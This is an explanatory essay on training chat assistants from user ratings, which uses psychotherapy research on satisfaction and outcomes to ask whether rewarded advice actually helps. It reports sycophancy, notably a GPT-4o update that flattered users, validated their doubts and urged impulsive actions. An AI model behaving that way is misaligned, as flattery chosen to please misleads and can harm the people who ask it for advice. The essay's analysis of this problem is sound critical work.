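# Lessons from psychotherapy for rewarding advice that helps rather than pleases

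## How assistants learn from ratings, and why psychotherapy is a useful comparison

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies train partly on people's ratings of their replies. This works well when people can immediately tell a good answer from a bad one. It works less well for personal advice, because people often like to hear that they are right and may find out only months later whether the advice was good. Psychotherapists have faced a similar problem for decades, and researchers have studied how closely clients' satisfaction with a treatment is related to their improvement.

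OpenAI ran into the problem in practice with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. It began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, a longer account published on 2 May, describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened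 its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The thumbs data were therefore a likely contributor, though perhaps not the only one, and neither account reports an experiment that separates the causes.

The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. In an A/B test, where a small number of users get the new version, those users seemed to like it. None of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test had correctly measured whether users liked the model.

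### From ratings to a trained assistant

Training on preferences usually begins with a model writing two or more replies to the same message. A judge picks the better one, and the records of these choices are called preference data. The judge may be a paid rater, an ordinary user or another model. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), for example, Anthropic had Claude write two replies to each of a set of invented relationship problems, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

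The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It reads a message and a reply and produces a single number, the score *s*. In the usual formula, the predicted probability that a judge prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. If the judge chose B, training lowers A's score a little and raises B's. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model can estimate which replies judges would favour on messages that nobody has rated, but its training includes no information about what happened to the person who asked.

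In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes replies to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. They also combine several signals, which at OpenAI include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Changing the weight on each signal can change which reply scores higher, even if the individual scores stay the same. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.6 and a flattering reply 0.4, while a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 0.3 and 0.8. With 90% of the weight on the main signal, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.57 to 0.44. With 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.56 to 0.48. These figures are invented, but such a shift would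 fit OpenAI's description of a primary signal that lost influence.

The evidence that raters reward agreement for its own sake is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices. It measured how often the preferred reply agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus how often it agreed less. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset where paid crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply, 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which drew its raters from five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the margin was often largest where the user was right. But for moral and interpersonal claims that the study's grader judged invalid, the cases nearest to bad personal advice, the margin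 was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The choice of raters and their instructions seems to matter as much as any general taste for flattery. Even a slight lean towards agreement in the data can grow when a model is trained to optimise for those preferences.

OpenAI's first remedy was to revise its use of feedback so that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That is better than relying on an immediate thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but it still measures satisfaction rather than whether the advice helped. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, the company went further and said it was improving how it measures real-world usefulness over time. The same post treats daily, weekly or monthly return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. They may be, but people also return to things that are merely pleasant.

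### Comforting a person and endorsing their view

Sycophancy is agreement or praise that an AI system gives because it pleases the user, when the facts do not warrant it. An assistant should still agree with a user who is right. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats echoing a false claim and flattering the user as separate behaviours, and a reply can easily contain one without the other.

For personal advice, the more important distinction is between comfort and endorsement. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues that companies should offer a mode of their assistants optimised for long-term well-being, holds that models trained on ratings learn to confuse the two. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who insists that the earth is flat and whose peers have just humiliated them for saying so. An assistant that agrees about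 the earth to soothe the user is sycophantic, but one that lectures on physics and ignores the humiliation also fails. A good reply can say both that the earth is round and that the experience sounds painful. *FIGS* therefore scores sticking to the facts and acknowledging feelings on separate scales. In its simulated conversations, eight widely used models tended to give in under sustained pressure or, when instructed to put accuracy first, to become cold.

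A rating does not record which part of the reply the rater was responding to. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for measuring how sycophantic a reply seems, found a consistent link between perceived sycophancy and perceived empathy, so a reward that favours warmth may also encourage endorsement. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, however, Yu and Rau (2026) showed about a thousand participants replies to conflict scenarios. The replies ranged from critical to effusively flattering, and trust and perceived competence rose with validation up to a point and then fell. But the scenarios were written for the study, and people in the middle of their own quarrel may want more support.

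### Correlations, group differences and levels

One of two statistics that recur throughout the therapy evidence is the correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures move together. For example, five clients might rate their satisfaction 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and improve by 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 points, respectively. Multiplying each client's distance from the average on one measure by their distance from the average on the other gives products that sum to 8. The squared distances sum to 10 on each measure, so *r* is 8/10, or 0.8. Correlations in research on people are usually much lower. At *r* = 0.3, if both measures follow a bell curve, the more satisfied of two randomly chosen clients is also the more improved about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

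The standardised difference, *d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of an individual from the average). If clients in one programme finish with an average depression score of 11, clients in another finish with 14, and the standard deviation is 6, then *d* is 3/6, or 0.5. A random client from the first programme would do better than a random client from the second about 64% of the time.

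A single *r* can mislead, because the same two measures may relate differently depending on what one compares. The table gives invented scores out of ten for three users of an assistant, each of whom could receive either an agreeing or a challenging reply.

| User | Agreeing reply: liking | Agreeing reply: later improvement | Challenging reply: liking | Challenging reply: later improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
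| Ana | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Ben | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Chloe | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If all three users receive the agreeing reply, those who like it more also improve more, and *r* is 1. Pooling all six possible results still gives an *r* of about 0.45, which many researchers would consider respectable. Yet each user prefers the reply that helps them less, so a developer who relied on the pooled figure and trained on preferences would choose the worse reply for all three. One could just as easily fill the table with numbers in which agreement helps. The example shows only that a correlation across users is not enough to determine whether each user prefers the reply that helps them more.

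Therapy research reports correlations at several such levels. Researchers can compare clients to see whether the more satisfied ones improve more. A correlation here can arise because people with milder problems or more cheerful temperaments both like their treatment and recover. Researchers can also average over each therapist's caseload, or over a whole programme, to see whether the therapists or programmes that clients like best get the best results. Averaging removes many of the differences between individual clients, though some therapists may receive easier cases. Finally, researchers can follow one client from week to week to see whether sessions the client liked more than usual come before better weeks than usual. This holds the person constant, but a good week at work may improve both the client's opinion of the session and the week that follows.

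Preference training makes a finer comparison than any of these, between alternative replies to one message from one person. It makes one reply more likely and another less likely, so a designer needs to know whether the reply people prefer is also the one that would do them more good. Therapists cannot show this directly, because each client hears only one response and experiences only its consequences. The studies by Bhattacharjee and colleagues do compare alternative replies, but they relate preference to agreement and do not report how people fared afterwards. Therapy correlations at other levels therefore provide evidence of varying strength about the designer's question but cannot settle it.

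### What therapy can contribute, and where the comparison fails

Many people already take private matters to AI. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports from a February survey that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 20% for medical advice. The rate for emotional support is about twice as high among adults under 30, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) gives a higher figure, 27% of adult internet users, but it counts anyone who has used a chatbot for advice, company or amusement. Of that group, 53% said they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, 39% had told it things they would not tell anyone else, and 35% said it sometimes agrees with them too much.

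Records of conversations also support this. Anthropic found that people sought personal guidance in about 6% of a large sample of Claude conversations from March and April 2026, most often about health, careers, relationships or money. Its automatic classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than a billion people now use ChatGPT alone, so even a small share is a lot of people.

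Psychotherapy resembles this use of AI in ways that matter for the design of a reward. In both, the problems are private and the helper usually hears one side of them. Results arrive late, so therapists and developers are tempted to judge by how the conversation felt. How much the person likes the helper may also affect whether they come back, what they disclose and how they rate the service. Anderson and colleagues draw this comparison when they remark that a trained therapist does not accept every narrative a client brings.

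That remark describes an ideal of good practice but isn't evidence that challenging clients helps, and therapists disagree about whether it does. The clinicians interviewed for *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) were divided over affirming a client's views. One thought it necessary in the situation under discussion, several said that agreeing by default holds people back, and some thought it depended on timing. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found users defending ChatGPT's agreeableness by citing the psychologist Carl Rogers's principle of unconditional positive regard. Rogers meant accepting the client as a person, which is compatible with doubting what the client says, so his principle supports comforting users better than it supports endorsing their views. Still, the therapy literature does not offer a simple case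 for bluntness.

The comparison also has limits. A therapy client has agreed to treatment, normally after some discussion of its aims and methods, and may expect parts of it to be uncomfortable. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to text a former partner has made no such agreement. Most people who ask for advice are also not patients, and a depression questionnaire would be a poor measure of whether career advice was good.

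Therapists train for years, and in many countries they must follow confidentiality rules and answer to a supervisor, a professional body or a licensing board, whereas assistants are not licensed. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned users against treating ChatGPT as a therapist because the conversations have no legal confidentiality. A mistake in a model's reward also affects more people than a therapist's misjudgement, because it reaches everyone who uses the model rather than one therapist's clients.

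Therapy sessions also recur, so a therapist who pressed too hard one week can notice the next week that the client has gone quiet, and ask about it. An assistant may have only one conversation with a user, and the transcript of someone who left offended can look much like that of someone who got what they needed.

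## Deciding what counts as help, and who decides

A developer who wants to reward helpful advice must first decide what the advice is supposed to improve. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to leave a secure job and retrain as a nurse, and then does it. A year later they may be more anxious and short of money, but think it was the best decision they ever made. Whether the advice helped depends on which of these a researcher measures. Therapy researchers face the same choice, and they have mostly used symptom scales, measures of daily functioning, goals that clients set for themselves, and clients' own accounts of what changed.

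### What therapy researchers measure

A symptom scale is a fixed questionnaire. People rate, for example, how often they have felt hopeless or slept badly in the past two weeks, and a researcher adds up the answers. Everyone answers the same questions, so treatments are easy to compare. But a person who starts with few symptoms, as most people asking for advice do, has little room to improve on the scale. Questions about daily functioning, such as how someone is managing at work or getting on with their family, come closer to what they wanted help with, though the answers also depend on things that no adviser controls, such as redundancies.

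Letting clients set their own goals partly solves this problem. Lloyd, Duncan and Cooper (2019), in *Goal measures for psychotherapy*, identified nine instruments that combine individual goals with standardised ratings of progress. In one well-known method, goal attainment scaling, the client and therapist write down in advance what each level of progress would look like, usually from −2 to +2, with 0 as the expected result. For a man who has stopped speaking to his brother, 0 might be one phone call within a month and +2 a visit. But people can choose goals that are too easy or mistaken. If the man rightly concludes that he is better off without his brother and drops the goal, he will still score badly on it. Goals also can't simply replace the standard scales. *From Goals to Gains* found that standard outcome measures reflected clients' progress on some kinds of goal more than on others.

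A researcher can also ask people after therapy what changed. This picks up benefits that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire, but memory is unreliable, and people who liked their therapist may give the therapy too much credit.

### Telling real change from measurement error

A questionnaire score can move when nothing about the person has changed, perhaps because they misread an item or answered on an unusually bad day. Reliable change is change too large for measurement error to be a likely explanation. The usual formula, which the psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax set out in 1991, divides a person's change by the typical error in a difference between two scores:

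Reliable change index = (later score − earlier score) / (SD × √(2 × (1 − reliability)))

SD is the standard deviation of scores before treatment. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and describes how consistent the questionnaire is when people have not changed. Researchers normally call a change reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below -1.96, which measurement error alone would produce about 5% of the time.

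For a depression questionnaire with a standard deviation of 6 and a reliability of 0.84, the denominator of the formula is 6 × √0.32, or about 3.4. A woman whose score falls from 18 to 11 has an index of −2.06, so she has reliably improved. If her score had fallen only to 12, the index would be −1.77 and she would not count as reliably improved. She might still have improved, but the questionnaire would be too imprecise to show it. A reliable improvement also doesn't show that the treatment caused it, since many people seek help when they feel worst and would have felt better later anyway.

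One conversation with an assistant will seldom change anyone's depression score by seven points, so a developer who labelled individual conversations this way would record "no reliable change" for nearly all of them. But measurement error largely averages out over thousands of users, and a comparison between two versions of an assistant could detect a much smaller difference.

Reliable change on a scale also doesn't always match how helpful clients say their treatment was. *How do we know whether treatment has failed* (2024), a study of counselling for young people, compared changes on a standard questionnaire with clients' descriptions of how helpful the counselling had been. Of those who reliably improved, 38% were below the median for helpfulness, and of those who showed no reliable change, 47% were at or above it. Both figures would be near 50% if the two measures were unrelated, so they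 suggest slight agreement, but the main analysis found no significant association. The helpfulness ratings corresponded more closely to progress on the young people's own goals, their experience of the service and their relationship with the counsellor.

One possible explanation is that the questionnaire missed real benefits; another is that young people who got on well with their counsellor overrated the help. *How do we know whether treatment has failed* concludes that judging success from symptom questionnaires alone is neither ethically nor scientifically justifiable. The same figures raise an equal problem for relying only on clients' accounts.

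### What clients value

In *Client-identified outcomes of individual psychotherapy*, Ladmanová, Řiháček and colleagues (2025) combined 177 qualitative studies from 24 countries, in which 2,908 clients described what therapy did for them. The team sorted the descriptions into 60 categories and then into ten clusters, one of which held changes they could not clearly attribute to therapy. Only one of the other nine covered changes in symptoms and problems. The rest included relationships, self-understanding, handling emotions, behaviour and attitude towards oneself. INPSY's *Giant meta-analysis of 177 studies* (2025), a summary from the institute where several of the researchers work, gives more specific examples, such as assertiveness, clearer personal values and less need for control.

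The study is good evidence that clients see benefits that a depression scale would miss. It is weaker evidence about how common or how large those benefits are, because qualitative studies are not designed to measure that. The number of clusters is also a poor guide to importance, since symptoms could be one cluster in nine and still be what most clients care about most.

An older and much smaller study suggests that they often are. Hasler, Moergeli and Schnyder (2004), in *Outcome of Psychiatric Treatment*, surveyed 97 former outpatients of a Zurich hospital nine to 21 months after their treatment ended. The patients ticked about 11 of 67 possible changes on average, and more than half reported a change in their sense of life's meaning or their attitude towards themselves. The ranking differed when the researchers asked for the three most important changes. Of the 84 patients who answered,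 37% named fears and anxiety, 33% named depressive symptoms, and 19% named activity and well-being, the next most common answer.

Of the 16 patients with adjustment disorders (trouble coping with a stressful event), seven (44%) named some kind of personal growth, about twice the rate in the whole sample. The group is small, but someone asking an assistant for advice about a divorce may have more in common with these patients than with a patient being treated for panic attacks. Hasler and colleagues also found that satisfaction was most closely related to changes in relationships, which were not what patients most often ranked as important. A satisfaction score may therefore weight outcomes differently than patients would.

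Professionals and the people they help can also disagree about what help should achieve. In *Consensus derived client outcomes and clinician actions*, separate panels of young people, clinicians and researchers rated possible outcomes for online mental health chat services over two rounds. All three panels endorsed reduced distress, feeling safe, being better able to seek help, and feeling heard and validated. But in the second round, 81% of the young people rated "goals, answers and direction" as very important or essential, compared with 55% of the clinicians.

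People reasonably want to feel heard in a conversation, but an assistant can also produce that feeling by endorsing whatever the user says. A developer who includes feeling heard in a reward should score it separately from any later change in the person's life. A sensible target for personal advice would start with the user's goal and add distress and daily functioning as checks, in case progress on the goal is harming other parts of the person's life too much.

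### Preferences about treatment and preferences between replies

Therapy research gives some support for letting people choose the kind of help they get. *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (2018) combined 53 studies with more than 16,000 clients. Clients who received the treatment or conditions they preferred had better outcomes than clients who received something they had not preferred, with a standardised difference of 0.28. This means that a randomly chosen client from the first group would do better than one from the second about 58% of the time.

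The difference in dropout was easier to notice. The odds of dropping out were 1.79 times as high for clients who did not get their preference. If 20% of the clients who got their preference dropped out, about 31% of the others would. Some of this gap may reflect disappointment at receiving an unwanted treatment, rather than any benefit of a good match. The size of the effect varied with the study's design, the client's diagnosis, and how and when researchers measured the outcome.

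The meta-analysis is evidence for respecting clients' choices about treatment, but it has little bearing on whether the reply a user likes better will do them more good. A client who asks for a structured treatment with exercises between sessions is choosing a way of working, usually with some idea of what it involves and some time to think. A user who clicks on the nicer of two replies, ten minutes after a row with a partner, is reacting to a few paragraphs. The results therefore do little to justify training assistants on user preferences.

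What a person asks for can conflict with how he reacts when he gets it. Suppose a man asks an assistant to be hard on his business plan because his friends are too polite. The assistant points out that he has counted the same revenue twice, and he gives the reply a thumbs-down. Standard preference training would learn from the thumbs-down and ignore the request. It seems better to give the request more weight, because he made it when he was calm and explained why he wanted criticism. His reaction is still useful evidence, since the criticism may have been wrong or needlessly harsh, and people sometimes discover that they do not want what they asked for. A designer could treat the rating as evidence about how well the assistant delivered the criticism, and ask him later whether he still wants criticism of this kind.

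### The charge of paternalism

Critics of well-being as a training target have a serious case that it is paternalistic, meaning that it overrides a person's choices for that person's own good. An adult has asked a question and shown which answer they prefer, and the developer proposes to give them a different one for their own good. The developer does not know better than the user what will be good for them, because it has never met them, has heard only one side of the story, and doesn't know what they have already tried. For example, a user who seems to be avoiding a difficult conversation with their husband may have good reason to be afraid of him.

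Developers cannot use the outcome measures to settle what counts as help without taking a position on how to live, because each measure contains one. Reasonable people disagree about whether advice on a failing marriage should aim at less distress this year, a marriage that lasts, or independence, and so do different religions and cultures. A client who dislikes a therapist's answer can find another therapist, but a company that builds an answer into a popular model would nudge all its users in the same direction, mostly without their noticing. OpenAI raises a related worry in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), arguing that training models to decide which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

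It is also hard to prove a paternalistic developer wrong. If a user objects to being challenged, the developer can call the objection defensiveness and count it as a sign that the challenge was needed. Rewarding later outcomes may make matters worse. An assistant rewarded more when people report less regret could learn to give better advice or to talk people out of regretting what they did.

Part of the reply is that every developer has to choose a target. Anderson and colleagues point out that the usual alternative is to optimise for engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives in the long run, and that nobody asked users about that choice either. This is a fair point, but it only shows that existing assistants have a similar problem and doesn't justify developers choosing users' goals.

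The objection is also weaker when the advice affects someone else. A user's right to run their own life does not include reading a partner's messages, for example, and the partner has no say in how the assistant behaves. This applies to much personal advice, because so many of the questions are about other people.

### Asking permission first

Therapists can find out what counts as help by asking the client. Early in treatment, many therapists discuss what the client wants to achieve and how they will work together, including whether the client would like to be challenged, and they return to these questions as treatment goes on. If a client has said she wants to stop losing friends, a therapist who later comments on how she talks about them is helping with that goal, whereas the same comment would be intrusive from someone she had asked only for sympathy.

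An assistant could do something similar. Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose whether it acts as a concierge, a collaborator or a coach. Suppose a user asks for help writing to her sister to say she won't be at the wedding. A concierge writes the message. A collaborator might first ask what she hopes her sister will understand from it. A coach might remind her that last month she wanted to repair the relationship, ask whether this message will help, and then write it if she still wants it. In the proposal, the assistant briefly explains why whenever it pushes back, citing the user's stated goals or the evidence, and the user can overrule it or switch roles at any time.

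This answers much of the charge, because the user picks the goal and decides how much challenge to accept, so the developer's views about marriage or ambition matter less. The proposal also fits the evidence on treatment preferences reasonably well, although those studies involved therapy clients and did not test roles for an AI system.

The default is the weak point, because many people never change a setting and most will keep whichever role the company starts them in. Labels matter too, since users would probably choose differently between "supportive" and "honest" than between "collaborator" and "coach", even if the assistant behaved identically. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and framing can still steer people, and say that these choices should be audited. Their proposed mode is also opt-in, so the ordinary assistant would stay as it is, and the people who would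 gain most from a second opinion may be among the least likely to switch the mode on.

A user may also choose flattery, and sometimes that is fine. Someone who asks for a pep talk before a job interview knows what they are getting. The harder case is a user who selects a warm, encouraging assistant and months later asks it whether it is safe to stop taking their medication. Choosing that tone was not a request for false reassurance. A role can reasonably determine how much unrequested criticism the assistant offers and how gently it puts things, but it should not change the facts the assistant gives.

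A single choice also cannot cover everything that comes later. Anderson and colleagues describe reported cases in which users mentioned growing distress and lost sleep while the assistant kept collaborating enthusiastically. They suggest that the assistant should slow down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different mode. This leaves the decision with the user except in more serious cases, where they propose that the assistant also suggest outside support.

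### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies on how their assistants should treat users' long-term interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the company's models to consider how to help users accomplish their long-term goals, but never to pursue aims that the instructions don't state or logically require. The assistant may politely push back on a request that seems to go against the user's interests, but should then respect the user's decision. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, it should assume that users have a "weak preference" for self-actualisation, kindness, truth and general flourishing. This assumption is a modest theory of what is good for people, and users can override it.

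OpenAI leans heavily towards leaving decisions to the user, as one of its examples shows. When someone with doubts about a boyfriend asks whether to break up with him, the assistant should reply that only they can decide, and ask when things began to change. Simply answering "yes" would break the rules. This protects the user from a stranger's snap judgement, but taken too far it would frustrate people who, like the young people on the chat-service panel, come for answers and direction.

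OpenAI also ranks its rules by who may override them. The rule against sycophancy is a default that users can switch off with an explicit instruction, so a person who asks for empty praise can have it. The assistant should not give empty praise merely because the user seems to want it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can also switch off this default, and their customers may not know. When a company does this, it has chosen the flattery for the user, so the argument from user autonomy does not apply. No user can switch off the rule against relationships with the assistant that undermine a person's capacity or desire for human relationships.

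Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude relies more on the model's own judgement. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, without being paternalistic or moralising. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, which is close to the idea of a considered preference. Users can ask for blunter feedback, but Anthropic treats honesty as nearly absolute and rules out even white lies. OpenAI's models should not tell white lies by default either, but an explicit instruction can lift that rule. Anthropic's approach gives the model more room to act on a concern the user has not raised, which also increases the risk that it misjudges what the user would endorse.

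Neither document guarantees that an assistant will behave as described. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that OpenAI's policy already prohibited sycophancy when the company released its flattering GPT-4o update. In March 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its released models still did not fully follow the Model Spec, and it published a set of tests to track the differences. Those tests compare the assistant's replies with the company's rules and do not measure how people fare after taking its advice.

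## Checking whether satisfaction tracks improvement

Satisfaction is much easier to measure than progress towards a goal, because a developer can ask about it at the end of any conversation, while progress may take months to appear. Satisfaction could serve as a proxy for progress if the people most satisfied with their help are usually the people it helps most. Mental health services have collected satisfaction scores for decades, and several research teams have compared those scores with changes in symptoms.

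### The Client Satisfaction Questionnaire

Many of these studies use the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire (CSQ-8), which exists in about 50 languages. Each of its eight questions has four possible answers, scored from 1 to 4, so totals run from 8 to 32. *A digital Norwegian version of the client satisfaction questionnaire 8* (Pedersen, Havnen and colleagues, 2022) analysed the answers of 338 patients who had just finished outpatient treatment in Trondheim. The table gives the share who chose one of the two more favourable answers.

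| Subject of the question | Favourable answers |
|---|---|
| Quality of the service | 72% |
| Whether it was the kind of service they wanted | 74% |
| Whether it met their needs | 64% |
| Whether they would recommend it to a friend | 87% |
| Amount of help received | 65% |
| Whether it helped them deal with their problems | 72% |
| Overall satisfaction | 71% |
| Whether they would come back | 80% |

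The average total was 23.7, compared with a midpoint of 20. The most common score was a perfect 32, which about 10% of patients gave. Earlier studies found more perfect scores, 13% for the Dutch version and 20% for the Castilian Spanish one. Researchers call this bunching near the top a ceiling effect. It hides the difference between content and delighted clients and makes two good services hard to tell apart.

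Satisfaction scores can also be high because people have little choice. McGrath, El-Vecih and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8 (CSQ-8)*, interviewed 337 people who used mental health and psychosocial services in north-west Syria. The average score was 27.5. Of the 46 least satisfied people, 45 said they would still come back, and the interviews suggested that many said this because they expected little and lacked other services. The question about recommending the service was misleading for a different reason. Of the 41 people who would not recommend it, 34 blamed the stigma of mental illness. Nearly all of these 34 were women, and many feared that recommending the service would reveal that they had used it.

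OpenAI treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, but this measure has a similar weakness. Some people return to a chatbot because they can't afford a professional or have nobody else to ask.

The way researchers ask matters too. Hasler, Moergeli and colleagues (2004), in *Patient Satisfaction With Outpatient Psychiatric Treatment*, a companion to their study of what former Zurich outpatients valued, found higher satisfaction scores among patients interviewed by telephone than among those who returned a form by post. The telephone group had not answered the letter, so the two groups may have differed anyway. But criticising a clinic aloud is probably harder than doing so in writing, and clients often hide dissatisfaction even from their own therapists.

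### Where satisfied patients improved more

The Norwegian patients also rated their symptoms of depression and anxiety before and after treatment, on a scale from 0 to 12. Among the 323 patients with enough data, those who were more satisfied tended to have improved more, with a correlation of 0.36 (published as −0.36 because a fall in symptoms counts as a negative change). Allowing for sampling error, the true figure is probably between about 0.26 and 0.45. At 0.36, the more satisfied of two randomly chosen patients would also be the more improved about 62% of the time. Satisfaction was therefore some guide to improvement, but a clinic that used it to judge individual patients' progress would often be wrong.

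A later study at the same centre, *Measuring patient satisfaction with four items* (Pedersen, Skliarova and colleagues, 2023), found a somewhat closer link. It used only four of the eight questions, with a new group of 467 patients. Satisfaction correlated at 0.46 with improvement in symptoms and at 0.53 with how well patients were functioning after treatment.

The questions themselves may explain part of the increase. Two of the four are about whether the service met the patient's needs and helped them deal with their problems. These questions about benefit make up half of the short version's score and a quarter of the long version's. A questionnaire that covers results should correlate with results to some extent. The difference between 0.36 and 0.46 is also small enough to be chance. Still, a person who rates a chatbot's reply seconds after reading it has no results to report, so the link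 between such ratings and later improvement could well be weaker than in Trondheim.

The 0.53 figure needs more caution because the researchers compared satisfaction with how well patients were functioning at the end of treatment, not with how much their functioning had changed. A patient who had managed well at work all along would count the same as one who had recovered.

Both studies also measured satisfaction only once, at about the same time as the final symptoms, so a good week could have improved a patient's ratings of both. They left out patients who did not complete the final questionnaires, and Pedersen, Skliarova and colleagues note that dissatisfied patients may be more likely to drop out. The true correlation would be higher than the published one if the missing patients were dissatisfied and had not improved, but lower if they were dissatisfied despite improving.

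The Zurich study suggests that satisfaction depends heavily on whether patients believe they have changed. Patients who reported no important change were less satisfied (*r* = −0.41), while those who named better coping with particular problems or symptoms as one of their most important changes were more satisfied (*r* = 0.33). But the study did not measure symptoms before and after treatment, and Hasler and colleagues cite earlier research that found only a weak correlation between satisfaction and change on a symptom checklist.

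Satisfaction also varied with diagnosis. Patients with depression, anxiety or adjustment disorders averaged 9.8 on a scale from 3 to 12, while patients with eating, personality or somatoform disorders (physical symptoms linked to psychological distress) averaged 7.9. A clinic that treated more of the second group could have lower scores without giving worse treatment. Similarly, an assistant whose users bring it harder problems could get lower ratings without giving worse advice.

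### When other people report the change

In the Norwegian studies, the same person reported both satisfaction and symptoms. In *Clinical outcome, consumer satisfaction, and ad hoc ratings of improvement*, Lambert, Salzer and Bickman (1998) instead collected reports of 199 adolescents' problems from several informants. They found that satisfaction was unrelated to measured change.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference from the Norwegian result. With 199 people, an observed correlation of zero would have a margin of error of about 0.14 either way, well short of 0.36. The type of client may explain some of the difference. Parents often arrange treatment for adolescents, who may not want it, whereas most adult outpatients have sought help themselves.

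Lambert and colleagues also looked at parents' general impressions of how much their child had improved. Services like such questions because they can ask them just once, after treatment, without needing a score from the start. But the parents' impressions were more closely related to their satisfaction than to the measured change. Parents may have answered from an overall feeling about the treatment instead of recalling how bad things had been before it.

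This is a practical problem for anyone who plans to follow up on an assistant's advice. If a message a month later asks "Did this help?", many of the answers could be second satisfaction ratings rather than measures of outcome. This is less likely with a specific question, such as whether a man who had stopped speaking to his brother has now phoned him.

Some evidence is less negative than the result from the 199 adolescents. In *How do we know whether treatment has failed*, the study of school counselling, three raters scored the young people's interviews for how helpful the counselling seemed. Their scores correlated at 0.45 with satisfaction but only 0.14 with change in distress over 12 weeks. With 50 young people, the plausible range for the second correlation is −0.14 to 0.40, so the result is compatible with no relationship or with one as strong as the Norwegian figure.

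### The Fort Bragg evaluation

A much larger test took place at Fort Bragg, a US army base in North Carolina, in the first half of the 1990s. An $80 million programme there offered soldiers' children a "continuum of care". It combined outpatient therapy, residential treatment and alternatives to hospital in one system, with case managers to make sure families got the services they needed. The planners expected coordinated care to improve children's mental health more than the usual separate services. An independent team compared children at Fort Bragg with children receiving traditional services at other sites.

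Weisz, Han and Valeri (1997) note in *More of What?*, a commentary on the evaluation, that parents in the new system at Fort Bragg gave significantly higher ratings than comparison parents on all nine questions about outpatient treatment. The Fort Bragg parents were also more satisfied with the intake assessment, but the groups differed less on residential care.

The Fort Bragg children did no better than the children at the comparison sites. *Clinical outcomes of a children's mental health managed care demonstration* (Lambert and Guthrie, 1996) compared 984 treated children aged 5 to 17 after six months and after a year. Both groups improved. The sites differed on only slightly more measures than chance would produce, and the differences favoured the comparison children about as often as the Fort Bragg children. The rate of reliable change was slightly higher at the comparison sites. The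 Fort Bragg programme also cost more than traditional care.

Weisz and colleagues point out that families tend to seek help when problems are at their worst, so some improvement was likely at Fort Bragg with or without treatment. An evaluator who looked only at that site could easily have called the programme a success, because the children improved markedly and their parents were pleased. An assistant's users may also ask for advice at their lowest point, feel better a month later and credit the assistant.

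Weisz and colleagues argue that the evaluation could not show what had failed, because there was little record of what the therapists did and no sign that anyone had chosen the treatments based on evidence that they worked. Coordination would not make ineffective treatments work. This is a good reason not to give up on coordinated care, but it does little to support using satisfaction as a proxy for improvement, since parents preferred the service even though it had no advantage in outcomes.

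Others pointed out that military families live unusual lives and that the comparison sites offered a broad range of services, which left Fort Bragg less room to do better. Families were also assigned to a system by where they lived, not at random, so differences between the families could have affected both the ratings and the outcomes.

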